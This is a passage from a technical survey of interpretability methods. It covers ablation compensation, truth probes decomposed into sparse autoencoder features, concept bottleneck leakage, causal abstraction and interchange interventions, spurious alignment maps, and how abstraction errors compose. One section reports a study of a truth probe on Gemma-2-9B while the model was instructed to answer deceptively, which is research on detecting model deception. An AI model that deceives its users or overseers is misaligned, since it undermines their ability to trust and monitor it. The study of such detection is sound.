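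Other parts of a network can also compensate for such a removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews findings that heads that normally suppress the answer do so less afterward, and that some of the compensation comes from rescaling the residual stream before a layer reads it. Rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger when one is removed.

The same could happen with a direction. If a researcher removes the country from the vector at "is", the upper layers may recompute it from the name of the ruin. Removing the country at every position and in every later layer would prevent this, but each additional removal risks damaging other information.

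Mueller recommends testing components both by removing their activity where they are active and by adding it where they are not. Adding activity can reveal a backup component that removal misses, but it can also reveal a pathway that never operates on ordinary prompts, and the two results look the same. A researcher can tell them apart by removing the main component and checking whether the suspected backup takes over without added activity.

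### A truth probe divided into features

A probe's direction can matter to the output even though most of what it points to does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a study from September, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. The model had instructions to answer deceptively. They divided each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

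h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i in the dictionary of 16,384 features, and fᵢ is that feature's strength on the current prompt. The probe's score is then approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), where w is the probe's weight vector.

They ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features, which is small but far above chance.

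They then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

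Choosing the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap: the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The effect rose to 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model depends on it to some extent. Alignment alone is a poor way to judge which features matter, because a feature that aligns closely with the probe but is inactive on these prompts has fᵢ near zero and adds almost nothing to the probe's score. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to that score, without using the model's output, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence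 against probes than the paper's title suggests.

Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest either. In one test, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This shows that the features influenced which word the model chose, but not that they represent truth or carry out the deception.

The study also found that it can be hard to identify what a probe reads. Logistic regression probes all reached at least 98% accuracy on the training data, whatever the penalty on large weights. Yet the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its 30 largest-weight features with the probe that had no penalty. The main tests used a different kind of probe, which doesn't require choosing a penalty. All of these tests used one model, one layer, one dictionary and one task.

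### Features that look alike

Where a feature's signal goes can help predict whether the feature affects the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that respond to the word "green" and favour similar output words. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

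The feature that seemed inactive connected most strongly to later features for colour codes on web pages. When the correct answer was the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the model's answer to the code for blue. A null result on one prompt may therefore show only that the feature wasn't relevant to that prompt.

To test this idea more widely, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's rank was 0.457 when Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the features' later connections improved this to 0.381, and adding the output words they make more likely improved it to 0.355. Connections are therefore useful for deciding which features to test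 first, but they can't replace the test, because there were only ten groups and the best result was still closer to guessing than to perfect.

### When the reading does feed the output

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing pattern and beak shape. These predictions are the probe reading, and another part of the network predicts the species from them alone, so changing the reading can change the output. However, the reading may contain information beyond the concept.

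Suppose there are four equally common species, two with spotted wings and two without. Knowing whether the wings are spotted gives 1 bit about the species. But the network might give the two spotted species scores of 0.95 and 0.85, and the others 0.15 and 0.05. Rounding these scores always gives the right answer about the spots. The unrounded score also identifies the species, so it carries 2 bits.

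Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the predicted one and Y is the label. The data processing inequality rules this out if Ĉ tells nothing more about Y to someone who already knows C. Leakage is therefore proof that the reading carries something about the label besides the concept it is named after.

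It also makes corrections unreliable. If a person sees a bird with spotted wings and sets the score to 1, the network may pick the species whose score is usually 0.95, even if the bird belongs to the other spotted species.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage by how much I(Ĉ;Y) exceeds I(C;Y), averaged over concepts. A negative difference means the model has learned the concept poorly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs, each trained once. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based version scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

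One remedy is to round each prediction to yes or no before passing it on, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. In the bird example, this reduces the reading to the 1 bit about spots. Rounding doesn't always prevent leakage, because a network could mispredict the spots on particular species and so reveal which species they are. Also, if the chosen concepts don't determine the species, a network without leakage can't identify every bird. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing all information through the bottleneck can substantially worsen performance.

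## Matching a variable to activations by intervention

Patching can show that part of an activation affects the answer, but not which variable that part stands for. Causal abstraction provides a stricter test. The researcher writes down an algorithm for the task, chooses which part of the activation should stand for each variable in the algorithm, and makes the same change to a variable and to its matching part of the activation. The match holds if the network then gives the same answer as the changed algorithm.

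Suppose a researcher suspects that part of the vector at the last token of "Machu Picchu" encodes the site's country. She replaces only that part with its value from a prompt about the Great Pyramid. If she is right, the model should now answer "Cairo" when asked for the country's capital, but still answer "the Incas" when asked who built the site. If the replacement transferred the identity of the site instead, both answers would change.

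Unlike a probe or an ordinary patch, this experiment tests V, H and Y together, because the algorithm determines the value V takes after the swap and the answer Y that should result.

### One definition for algorithms and networks

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. The algorithm's variables are its inputs, intermediate quantities and output, and the network's are the individual numbers in its activations. Intervening on a variable replaces its mechanism with a constant.

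An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of numbers in the network, and a rule for reading the variable's value from that set. The sets don't overlap, and numbers that match no variable go into a leftover set. Together the rules form a function τ, which turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Another function, ω, turns interventions on the sets into interventions on the variables. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

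τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

The two models then give the same results under each change as well as in ordinary runs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable, which is why the definition also needs an alignment.

### A swap worked through with numbers

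In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four values a, b, c and d, and the answer is "yes" if a=b and c=d are both true or both false. An obvious algorithm computes V₁ = (a=b) and V₂ = (c=d), then checks whether they are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a small network for the task by hand. The version here has negative signs on the last two weights, which the task requires. Its first layer computes

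H = (max(0, a−b), max(0, b−a), max(0, c−d), max(0, d−c)).

The first two numbers add up to p = |a−b| and the last two to q = |c−d|. The later layers compute

max(0, |p−q| − 0.99(p+q)),

and the network answers "yes" if the result is 0. That happens when p and q are both 0. If only one of them is 0, the result is 1% of the other, so the answer is "no". If neither is 0 and the inputs are single digits, the expression is negative before the network cuts it off at 0, and the answer is "yes" again.

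The alignment matches V₁ to the first two numbers of H, and V₁ is true when they are equal. It matches V₂ to the last two in the same way. The researcher now runs the network on a base input and a source input, and copies the first two numbers from the source run into the base run:

| Run | V₁ | V₂ | H | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 3, 3, 5, 2 | true | false | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0.03 | no |
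| Source: 1, 5, 7, 7 | false | true | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 0.04 | no |
| Base with the source's V₁ | false | false | (0, 4, 3, 0) | 0 | yes |

The algorithm also predicts "yes", since two false values are equal. Both original runs answer "no", so the swap cannot have produced "yes" by copying the source's answer.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. As in any patch, the inserted values come from a real run. In this example, the resulting combination could also occur without an intervention, because the input 1, 5, 5, 2 would produce the same four numbers.

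Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100%. Matching V₁ to the first number alone, which is positive only when a is larger than b, would lower the accuracy to 11/16, or 69%. This assumes that each pair matches half the time and that, when it doesn't, either member is equally likely to be the larger. Swapping a number with no role in the task would still score 50%, because base and source agree on V₁ half the time and the answer should then stay the same. A network that scores 80% and handles all the swaps that should change nothing has therefore responded correctly to only 60% of the others.

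### Learning which part to swap

Trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on hierarchical equality found no alignment that gave each variable its own neurons, but did find an alignment after rotating the activations.

To see why a rotation helps, suppose two neurons hold p+q and p−q instead of p and q. The base input above gives (3, −3) and the source gives (4, 4). Copying only the first neuron from the source would change both p and q. But the component along (1, 1)/√2 depends only on p, and replacing the base's component with the source's gives (7, 1), which is correct for p = 4 and q = 3.

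Distributed alignment search learns such directions. Let R be a matrix whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and let h_b and h_s be the base and source activations. The swap is

h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(Rh_s − Rh_b).

If R has only one row, this is the one-direction patch. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of rows, collects many pairs of base and source inputs, and uses the algorithm to compute the right answer after each swap. Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict V, R is trained to make the network more likely to give those answers. Gradient descent adjusts only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

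An alignment map φ can be any invertible function of a layer's activation, such as a rotation. The researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's resulting coordinates with the source's, and applies the inverse of φ to get an activation the network can use. A researcher who uses a linear map assumes that the network stores variables along directions. More flexible maps can find variables stored in other ways, but they can also produce a match that reveals little about the network.

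### When the map does the algorithm's work

In a circuit adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, one layer contains D₁ = (a=b) and D₂, the answer to the whole task, and the later layers only copy D₂ to the output. An invertible map can redescribe this layer as V₁ = D₁ and V₂ = (D₁=D₂), which is true exactly when c=d.

On the base input 3, 3, 5, 2, D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so V₂ is false. Suppose we set V₁ to false and keep V₂. The inverse map back to the original coordinates must then set D₁ to false and D₂ to true. The circuit outputs "yes", as the two-step algorithm predicts. But the inverse map computed the comparison and wrote the result into D₂, and the circuit only copied it.

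Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen very generally. If alignment maps can be any invertible functions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite texts meet this condition.
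- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order compatible with the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values which inputs, or earlier swaps, can produce.

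The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* builds the map layer by layer. In each layer, it first gives every activation that can occur before a swap there new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the activation. This is possible because there are countably many such activations and uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate then also identifies the input and any earlier swaps, so it determines the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far.

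A swap combines coordinates from different runs. The inverse map can be defined to send a new combination to any activation. In the proof, it sends each new combination to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's predicted answer. The third premise guarantees that such activations exist.

For example, a model might go straight from ruin to capital without computing the country. The map could give Machu Picchu the coordinates (12, 57) and the Great Pyramid (31, 84). Replacing Machu Picchu's first coordinate with the Great Pyramid's gives (31, 57), which no prompt produces. The inverse map can send this point to an activation that makes the model output "Cairo". The experiment would then appear to show that the first coordinate represents the country.

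The premises are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second premise before training if their activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem's bigger limitation is that it shows only that a map exists, not whether anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

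### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps. They compared maps that left the neurons unchanged, linear maps like those in distributed alignment search, and nonlinear maps made from invertible neural networks.

Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. Interchange intervention accuracy for the two-equality algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. Even in untrained, randomly initialised networks, the most complex nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in the first layer.

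The theorem guarantees that a match exists, but training may not find it. For an algorithm that copied *a* into an intermediate variable and then computed the answer, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the layers did contain *a*, and that the nonlinear map was too small to use it.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

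Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. They also matched the algorithm to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, though less accurately, and neither model could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy throughout training.

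The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights doesn't compute who receives the mango, so the map must have learned to do so from the answers used to train it.

An alignment map can learn which activation makes the network give each required answer, just as a powerful probe can memorise each ruin's country. Intervening doesn't prevent this, because training directly rewards the map when the network gives the output the researcher hopes to see. Sutter, Minder and colleagues expect a repeat of the debate about probe complexity, which they note never produced an agreed solution.

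### Replies to the theorem

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The proof then no longer applies, because a rotation can't send each new combination of coordinates to an activation the researcher chooses. Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the Pythia experiment, where their accuracy roughly followed the largest model's own performance as it trained. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of a task.

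Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. But researchers found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored them nonlinearly, with the direction of a symbol's vector encoding its identity and the magnitude encoding its position in the sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that no one has yet shown a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but a failed linear match doesn't prove that the variable is absent.

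Geiger and Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, accept the theorem in their reply with Harding. They say a network implements an algorithm if some map in the permitted class matches the two, because the map then gives full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that this does not make the algorithm a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the match.

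Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she does this by judging whether each pair is the same, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the original test didn't show a general understanding of sameness. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which linear matches helped predict how models would do on variants of a task, such as the same price question in a different currency.

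Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies, because it guarantees a map that works on every possible input, including any the researcher holds back. But constructing that map requires complete information about the network, and a researcher has to learn a map from examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. The maps had worked on new examples drawn from the same data as the training set, so a useful test has to change something the map could have memorised. For the country variable, the test should use ruins that were not in the training set, and preferably new questions about their countries.

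Researchers could also penalise complex maps. As training of the largest Pythia model progressed, simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient for a perfect match, so the complexity a match requires reflects something about the network. But researchers have no theory for deciding how much accuracy justifies a more complex map. It is easier to compare the same map on a trained and a randomly initialised network, which would have shown immediately that the 100% result did not depend on training.

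### Spurious matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that no English speaker follows: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A language model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect these two directions and so falsely match the rule to the model.

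Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n control the verb, which is plural when n is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, with n = −3. Swapping a woman's activation into a man's sentence along a direction halfway between g and n raises n by only 1, so the verb stays singular. Now take the invertible linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − 3g).

The man's sentence becomes (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the woman's value gives (1, 0), and the inverse map turns this into g = 1 and n = 3. The model now favours "are", although gender never affected n in an ordinary run.

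Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can create one if the two directions exist and activations of each class lie close enough together relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In experiments on the language model Pythia-1B, rotating the activation and then applying an invertible linear map to just two coordinates was enough to make gender control verb number. The effects were much stronger than with a rotation alone.

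They also studied a more realistic case, two-digit addition. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens and gets 91. If a researcher replaces the carry with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should become 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such sums. Earlier work had failed to match the carry variable to the model's activations with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

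Further tests suggested that this match was spurious too. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that raised or lowered the answer by 10. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition would require. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than random removal would explain, and backup components could have compensated for some of the damage, so the removal test alone doesn't prove that the model ignores these dimensions.

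For the real rule that the subject's number determines the verb, the two directions were not at right angles, and ordinary prompts already lay in the regions that produced their correct verbs. Checking this geometry usefully supplements interchange intervention accuracy, though the researchers showed the contrast on only a few tasks.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a subspace illusion in which a patch combines a direction that the next layer doesn't read with one that affects the output but is dormant on ordinary prompts. In a 2024 reply, summarised by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argue that a match isn't false just because it uses a direction the next layer doesn't read. For example, two neurons might each hold the country, while the next layer reads only one. Swapping along a direction that covers both neurons gives them values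 that an ordinary prompt would produce, so the match is sound even though half of the direction has no effect on the output.

This answers the objection when ordinary prompts already vary along the part of the direction that affects the output. If they don't, the patch shows that the researcher can control the network, but not that the network normally uses the pathway. Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the subspace illusion as a special case of parasite features. In other cases of parasite features, the direction that changes the output is active on ordinary inputs. A swap may then produce an activation that looks normal but that the model would never compute from that prompt, so checking for unusual activations wouldn't catch every false match.

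### Several algorithms for one network

Other critics point out that one network can match several algorithms, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues with showing both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the alignment between a given network and algorithm isn't unique.

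Some of these matches are compatible. For example, a network can match both the algorithm that computes both equalities and a less detailed version that computes a=b and then finishes in one step. Other matches seem to conflict. The circuit that holds D₁ and D₂ matches both an algorithm that copies a finished answer and one that still has to compare V₁ with V₂. Changing a=b at this layer has no effect on the output in the first algorithm but reverses the answer in the second. Both predictions are correct, because changing D₁ does not change D₂, whereas changing V₁ through the map does. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is therefore incomplete without the alignment map.

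A less accurate algorithm can be the better explanation. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and the simple two-equality algorithm would fit slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simple one may still explain more. With it, a researcher can say that the network misrepresents that pair, and it may make better predictions about untested pairs.

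## When causal links and abstractions can be joined

An intervention usually establishes one step of an explanation. If one experiment shows that changing an attention head in a lower layer changes the country represented at the word "is", and another shows that changing this country changes the answer, it doesn't follow that changing the head changes the answer.

The philosopher Ned Hall gave the standard counterexample, which Mueller applies to neural networks. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would have died without ducking. But the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it there would have been no danger.

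The hiker's survival depends on ducking only when the boulder is coming. Without the boulder, the hiker stays upright and is unharmed.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose a prompt says that most visitors to Machu Picchu stay in Cuzco, then asks for the country's capital. Suppose also that one attention head suppresses "Cuzco" as an answer. Deleting "Cuzco" from the prompt switches the head off, and switching the head off while the prompt still mentions Cuzco changes the answer from "Lima" to "Cuzco". But deleting "Cuzco" leaves the answer as "Lima", because the model then has no wrong city to suppress.

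Philosophers disagree about whether the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory underlies most intervention methods, came to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. By that definition, the boulder would be a cause. Mueller sides with those who hold that causation is transitive only under certain conditions. The choice of definition doesn't affect what an experiment would find, because the hiker still survives when the boulder is removed.

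### Halpern's conditions

Mueller reports two sets of conditions, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, under which C must depend on A if B depends on A and C depends on B.

The first set concerns two values of A, a₁ and a₂. Setting A to a₁ must give B the value b₁, which must give C the value c₁. Setting A to a₂ must give B the value b₂, and A = a₂ together with B = b₂ must give C a different value, c₂. The hiker example fails this last requirement because the hiker still survives when there is no boulder and no ducking. Checking the requirement takes nearly as much work as testing the whole chain, since the researcher has to know what value C takes once A has changed.

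The second set of conditions is sufficient but not necessary. They require that A can bring about every value of B and that every causal path from A to C passes through B. Suppose C differs between two values of B. One setting of A produces the first value and another produces the second. Because A affects C only through B, C also differs between those two settings. The hiker example fails these conditions too, because the boulder can also affect the outcome by hitting the hiker. In Mueller's example of a chain whose first event does cause its last, one billiard ball hits a second, which sinks a third.

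### Neurons, heads and whole layers

Mueller argues that neither set is likely to hold between the small components that researchers usually study. Many neurons influence B at once, so a single neuron A is unlikely to fix B's value by itself. There are also many paths from A to C, 1,000 if one layer of 1,000 neurons lies between them and a million if two such layers do. He sees no reason to expect single neurons, heads or sparse autoencoder features to be bottlenecks through which all those paths must pass.

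The argument about paths is the stronger of the two. On a single prompt, the rest of the network's computation is fixed, so setting A determines B, even if many other neurons also influence B. But setting A may change B only slightly, whereas the experiment on the second link may have replaced B's value completely.

For small changes, the effects along different paths add up:

effect of A on C = (effect of A on B) × (effect of B on C) + effect of all paths that avoid B.

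Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5, and raising B by 1 raises C by 2. The path through B then contributes 1 to A's effect on C. If the other paths contribute −1, C doesn't depend on A, as with the boulder. If they contribute −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. If they contribute −3, raising A lowers C, although both measured links are positive.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in most trained networks, so C will usually depend on A to some extent. The two separate links don't show how strong that dependence is or its direction. Partial cancellation is quite plausible, given the evidence that some components compensate for changes in others.

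Mueller allows one exception, suggesting that causal chains through a layer's entire residual vector would be transitive because all the layer's information ends up there. Like the data processing inequality, this holds only if the chain includes the vectors at every position, and only for the next token.

Two causal links can fail to join even at a complete bottleneck, because changing one neuron can't produce every possible value of a layer. Suppose a layer H consists of two numbers, neuron A changes only the first, and the upper layers use only the second. Then H depends on A, the output depends on H, and every path from A to the output passes through H, but the output doesn't depend on A. This is the causal counterpart of the activation made of two independent bits, for which the information-theoretic lower bound was zero.

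Joining the links would be safe if the researcher tested the second link with values of H that A can produce. To do that, she could change A, store the layer's resulting activations and patch them into the original run. But the model would then give the same answer as it does when A changes, so she would have measured the end-to-end link anyway.

A bottleneck saves work only when it has few possible values. A researcher could safely join the two links if one component held only the country, every path from the ruin's name to the answer passed through that component, and changing the ruin could set it to any country. Mueller calls for methods that would show whether networks contain such interpretable bottlenecks and how common they are.

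### Where a succession feature comes from

Methods that keep only components with a clear effect on the output can miss the steps that produce those components. In 2024, Marks and colleagues looked for the features that make Pythia-70M predict "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. They found two mechanisms that work together, one that copies earlier elements of the list and one that promotes the next item in any ordered series. In their diagram, the second mechanism starts with a succession feature in the attention of layer 3. Nothing leads into this feature, so the diagram doesn't show how the model computes it.

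Mueller ran the same method again but measured effects on the succession feature's activation instead of on the output. This revealed features that were missing from the first diagram. Some features in layer 0 respond to specific numbers. They feed features in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers in any order, and these feed features in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences. In another series, the first features respond to all commas and later ones respond only to commas within lists of numbers.

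The new diagram also contained features active inside citations, probably because the texts in this experiment had many citations with numbers. Including every local dependence would soon make such a diagram unreadable. Mueller suggests keeping at least some of these dependences when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise. For editing or pruning a model, he thinks it may be enough to keep the components that directly affect the output.

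This is a single example, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. He doesn't report how much the early features affect the prediction of "4". Their absence from the first diagram could mean they have a small effect or none.

### Stacking exact abstractions

Researchers also join whole descriptions of a network. For example, one abstraction might match a language model to an algorithm that finds a site's country and then that country's capital. Another might match that algorithm to a simpler one that works out only whether the site is in Africa and, from that, whether the capital is.

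If both matches are exact, the model also matches the simpler algorithm exactly. Let τ₁ translate states of the network into states of the country algorithm, and let ω₁ translate the interventions. Let τ₂ and ω₂ do the same from the country algorithm to the continent algorithm. For an intervention i on the network,

τ₂(τ₁(network after i)) = τ₂(country algorithm after ω₁(i)) = continent algorithm after ω₂(ω₁(i)).

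The two steps use the first and second abstractions in turn. This requires only that ω₂ can translate the intervention that ω₁ produces. Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact transformations compose in this way, and Beckers and Halpern proved a similar result for a stricter definition in 2019. The underlying condition is that translating before the model runs must give the same result as translating after. Lorenz and Tull call this the fundamental rule of abstraction in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026).

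### Small errors that become a large one

An abstraction rarely matches a trained network exactly, so it matters how the errors combine. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that two small errors can combine into a much larger one. Someone who repeatedly simplifies a model and checks each version only against the previous one could end up far from the original without noticing.

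Their example is a room with two air conditioners, where each air conditioner's setting and the room's temperature range from 1 to 100. When both air conditioners are set to 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n². When only the first is set to 100, it is proportional to 1/n³. When the first is at any other setting, it is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, so the temperature is nearly always 1.

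The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner and averages over its settings. The second simplification does the same with the first air conditioner. With both set to 100, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (P) | 61.2% | 15.3% | 23.5% |
| After one simplification (Q) | 83.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
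| After both (R) | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

Rischel and Weichwald first compare the models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the extra loss from predicting with Q when P is correct. The divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. (These figures use natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.)

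The total exceeds 0.22 + 0.39 because each divergence weights its errors by a different distribution. The joined divergence is

D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + Σ P(x) ln(Q(x)/R(x)).

The second simplification makes the higher temperatures up to about 100 times less likely, a log ratio of about 4.6. Measured by itself, this step contributes only 0.39, because its log ratios are weighted by Q, which gives temperatures of 3 or more a probability of only 6.6%. The original model, P, gives them 23.5%, so weighting the same log ratios by P raises the step's contribution to 1.30. Adding the first step's 0.22 gives a total of 1.52.

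Rischel and Weichwald prove that the joined divergence can exceed any chosen number even when the divergence of each step is as close to zero as one likes.

Their alternative is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides whether a value is drawn from P or Q, the divergence is the mutual information between the toss and the value. If P and Q are nearly the same, the value gives little information about the toss.

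Two properties of this distance limit how much the errors can grow. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. By the data processing inequality, processing both distributions in the same way can't increase the distance between them, so translating an error to a simpler level never makes it larger.

Rischel and Weichwald define the error of an abstraction as its largest Jensen–Shannon distance over all interventions on the simpler model. They prove that the error of two stacked abstractions is at most the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the separate errors are 0.2 and 0.22, and the error of the stacked abstraction is 0.37, below the limit of 0.42.

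The bound uses Jensen–Shannon distance, which has a maximum and so barely distinguishes a model that assigns an event a very low probability from one that assigns it almost zero. A developer who cares about rare harmful outputs may therefore need the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and should then compare the simplest model directly with the original.

### Two exact links inside one abstraction

The bound for stacked abstractions doesn't apply to consecutive links within a single abstraction. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves this with a counterexample. In the detailed model, X affects Z both directly and through Y. The simpler model leaves out the direct link. It can predict the effect of X on Y and the effect of Y on Z without error and still get the effect of X on Z wrong.

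The proof has no numbers, but a version of the landmark task shows how this can happen. Suppose half the prompts name an African site, and the vector at "is" correctly indicates whether the site is in Africa. The upper layers can still read the site's name through attention, and the model gives an African capital only if both the vector and the name indicate Africa.

| Intervention | Result measured | Network | Chain |
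|---|---|---|---|
| Make the site African | Vector indicates Africa | 100% | 100% |
| Make the vector indicate Africa | African capital | 50% | 50% |
| Make the site African | African capital | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, half the prompts still name a site outside Africa, so the model gives an African capital only for the other half. The chain reproduces that average. But changing the site makes the name and the vector agree on every prompt, whereas they did not always agree in the second row's test. Nothing cancels out here, unlike in the boulder example. Both tests were accurate, but they covered different combinations of name and vector.

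Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar result for two causes of the same outcome. An abstraction may have no error when a researcher changes either cause alone, but have one when she changes both. They conclude that testing the parts can't replace testing the combinations. In an algorithm with three variables, such as site, country and capital, there are 12 ways to choose one group of variables to change and a separate group to observe. With ten variables, there are 57,002. A researcher can skip many of these because the first group has no effect on the second.

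Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter kind of abstraction that must match each mechanism in the algorithm as well as the results of interventions. They leave open how often typical abstractions would meet this standard.

For stacked abstractions, Zennaro and colleagues confirm that the joined error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. It can even be smaller than the first error, because the second step may undo a mistake or discard the detail that was wrong. An abstraction that maps every state of a network to the same value has no consistency error but carries no information, so a researcher who joins abstractions should also check how much information survives. Zennaro and colleagues measure information loss by mapping to the simpler model and back, then comparing the result with the detailed model.

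### Average errors and the choice of interventions

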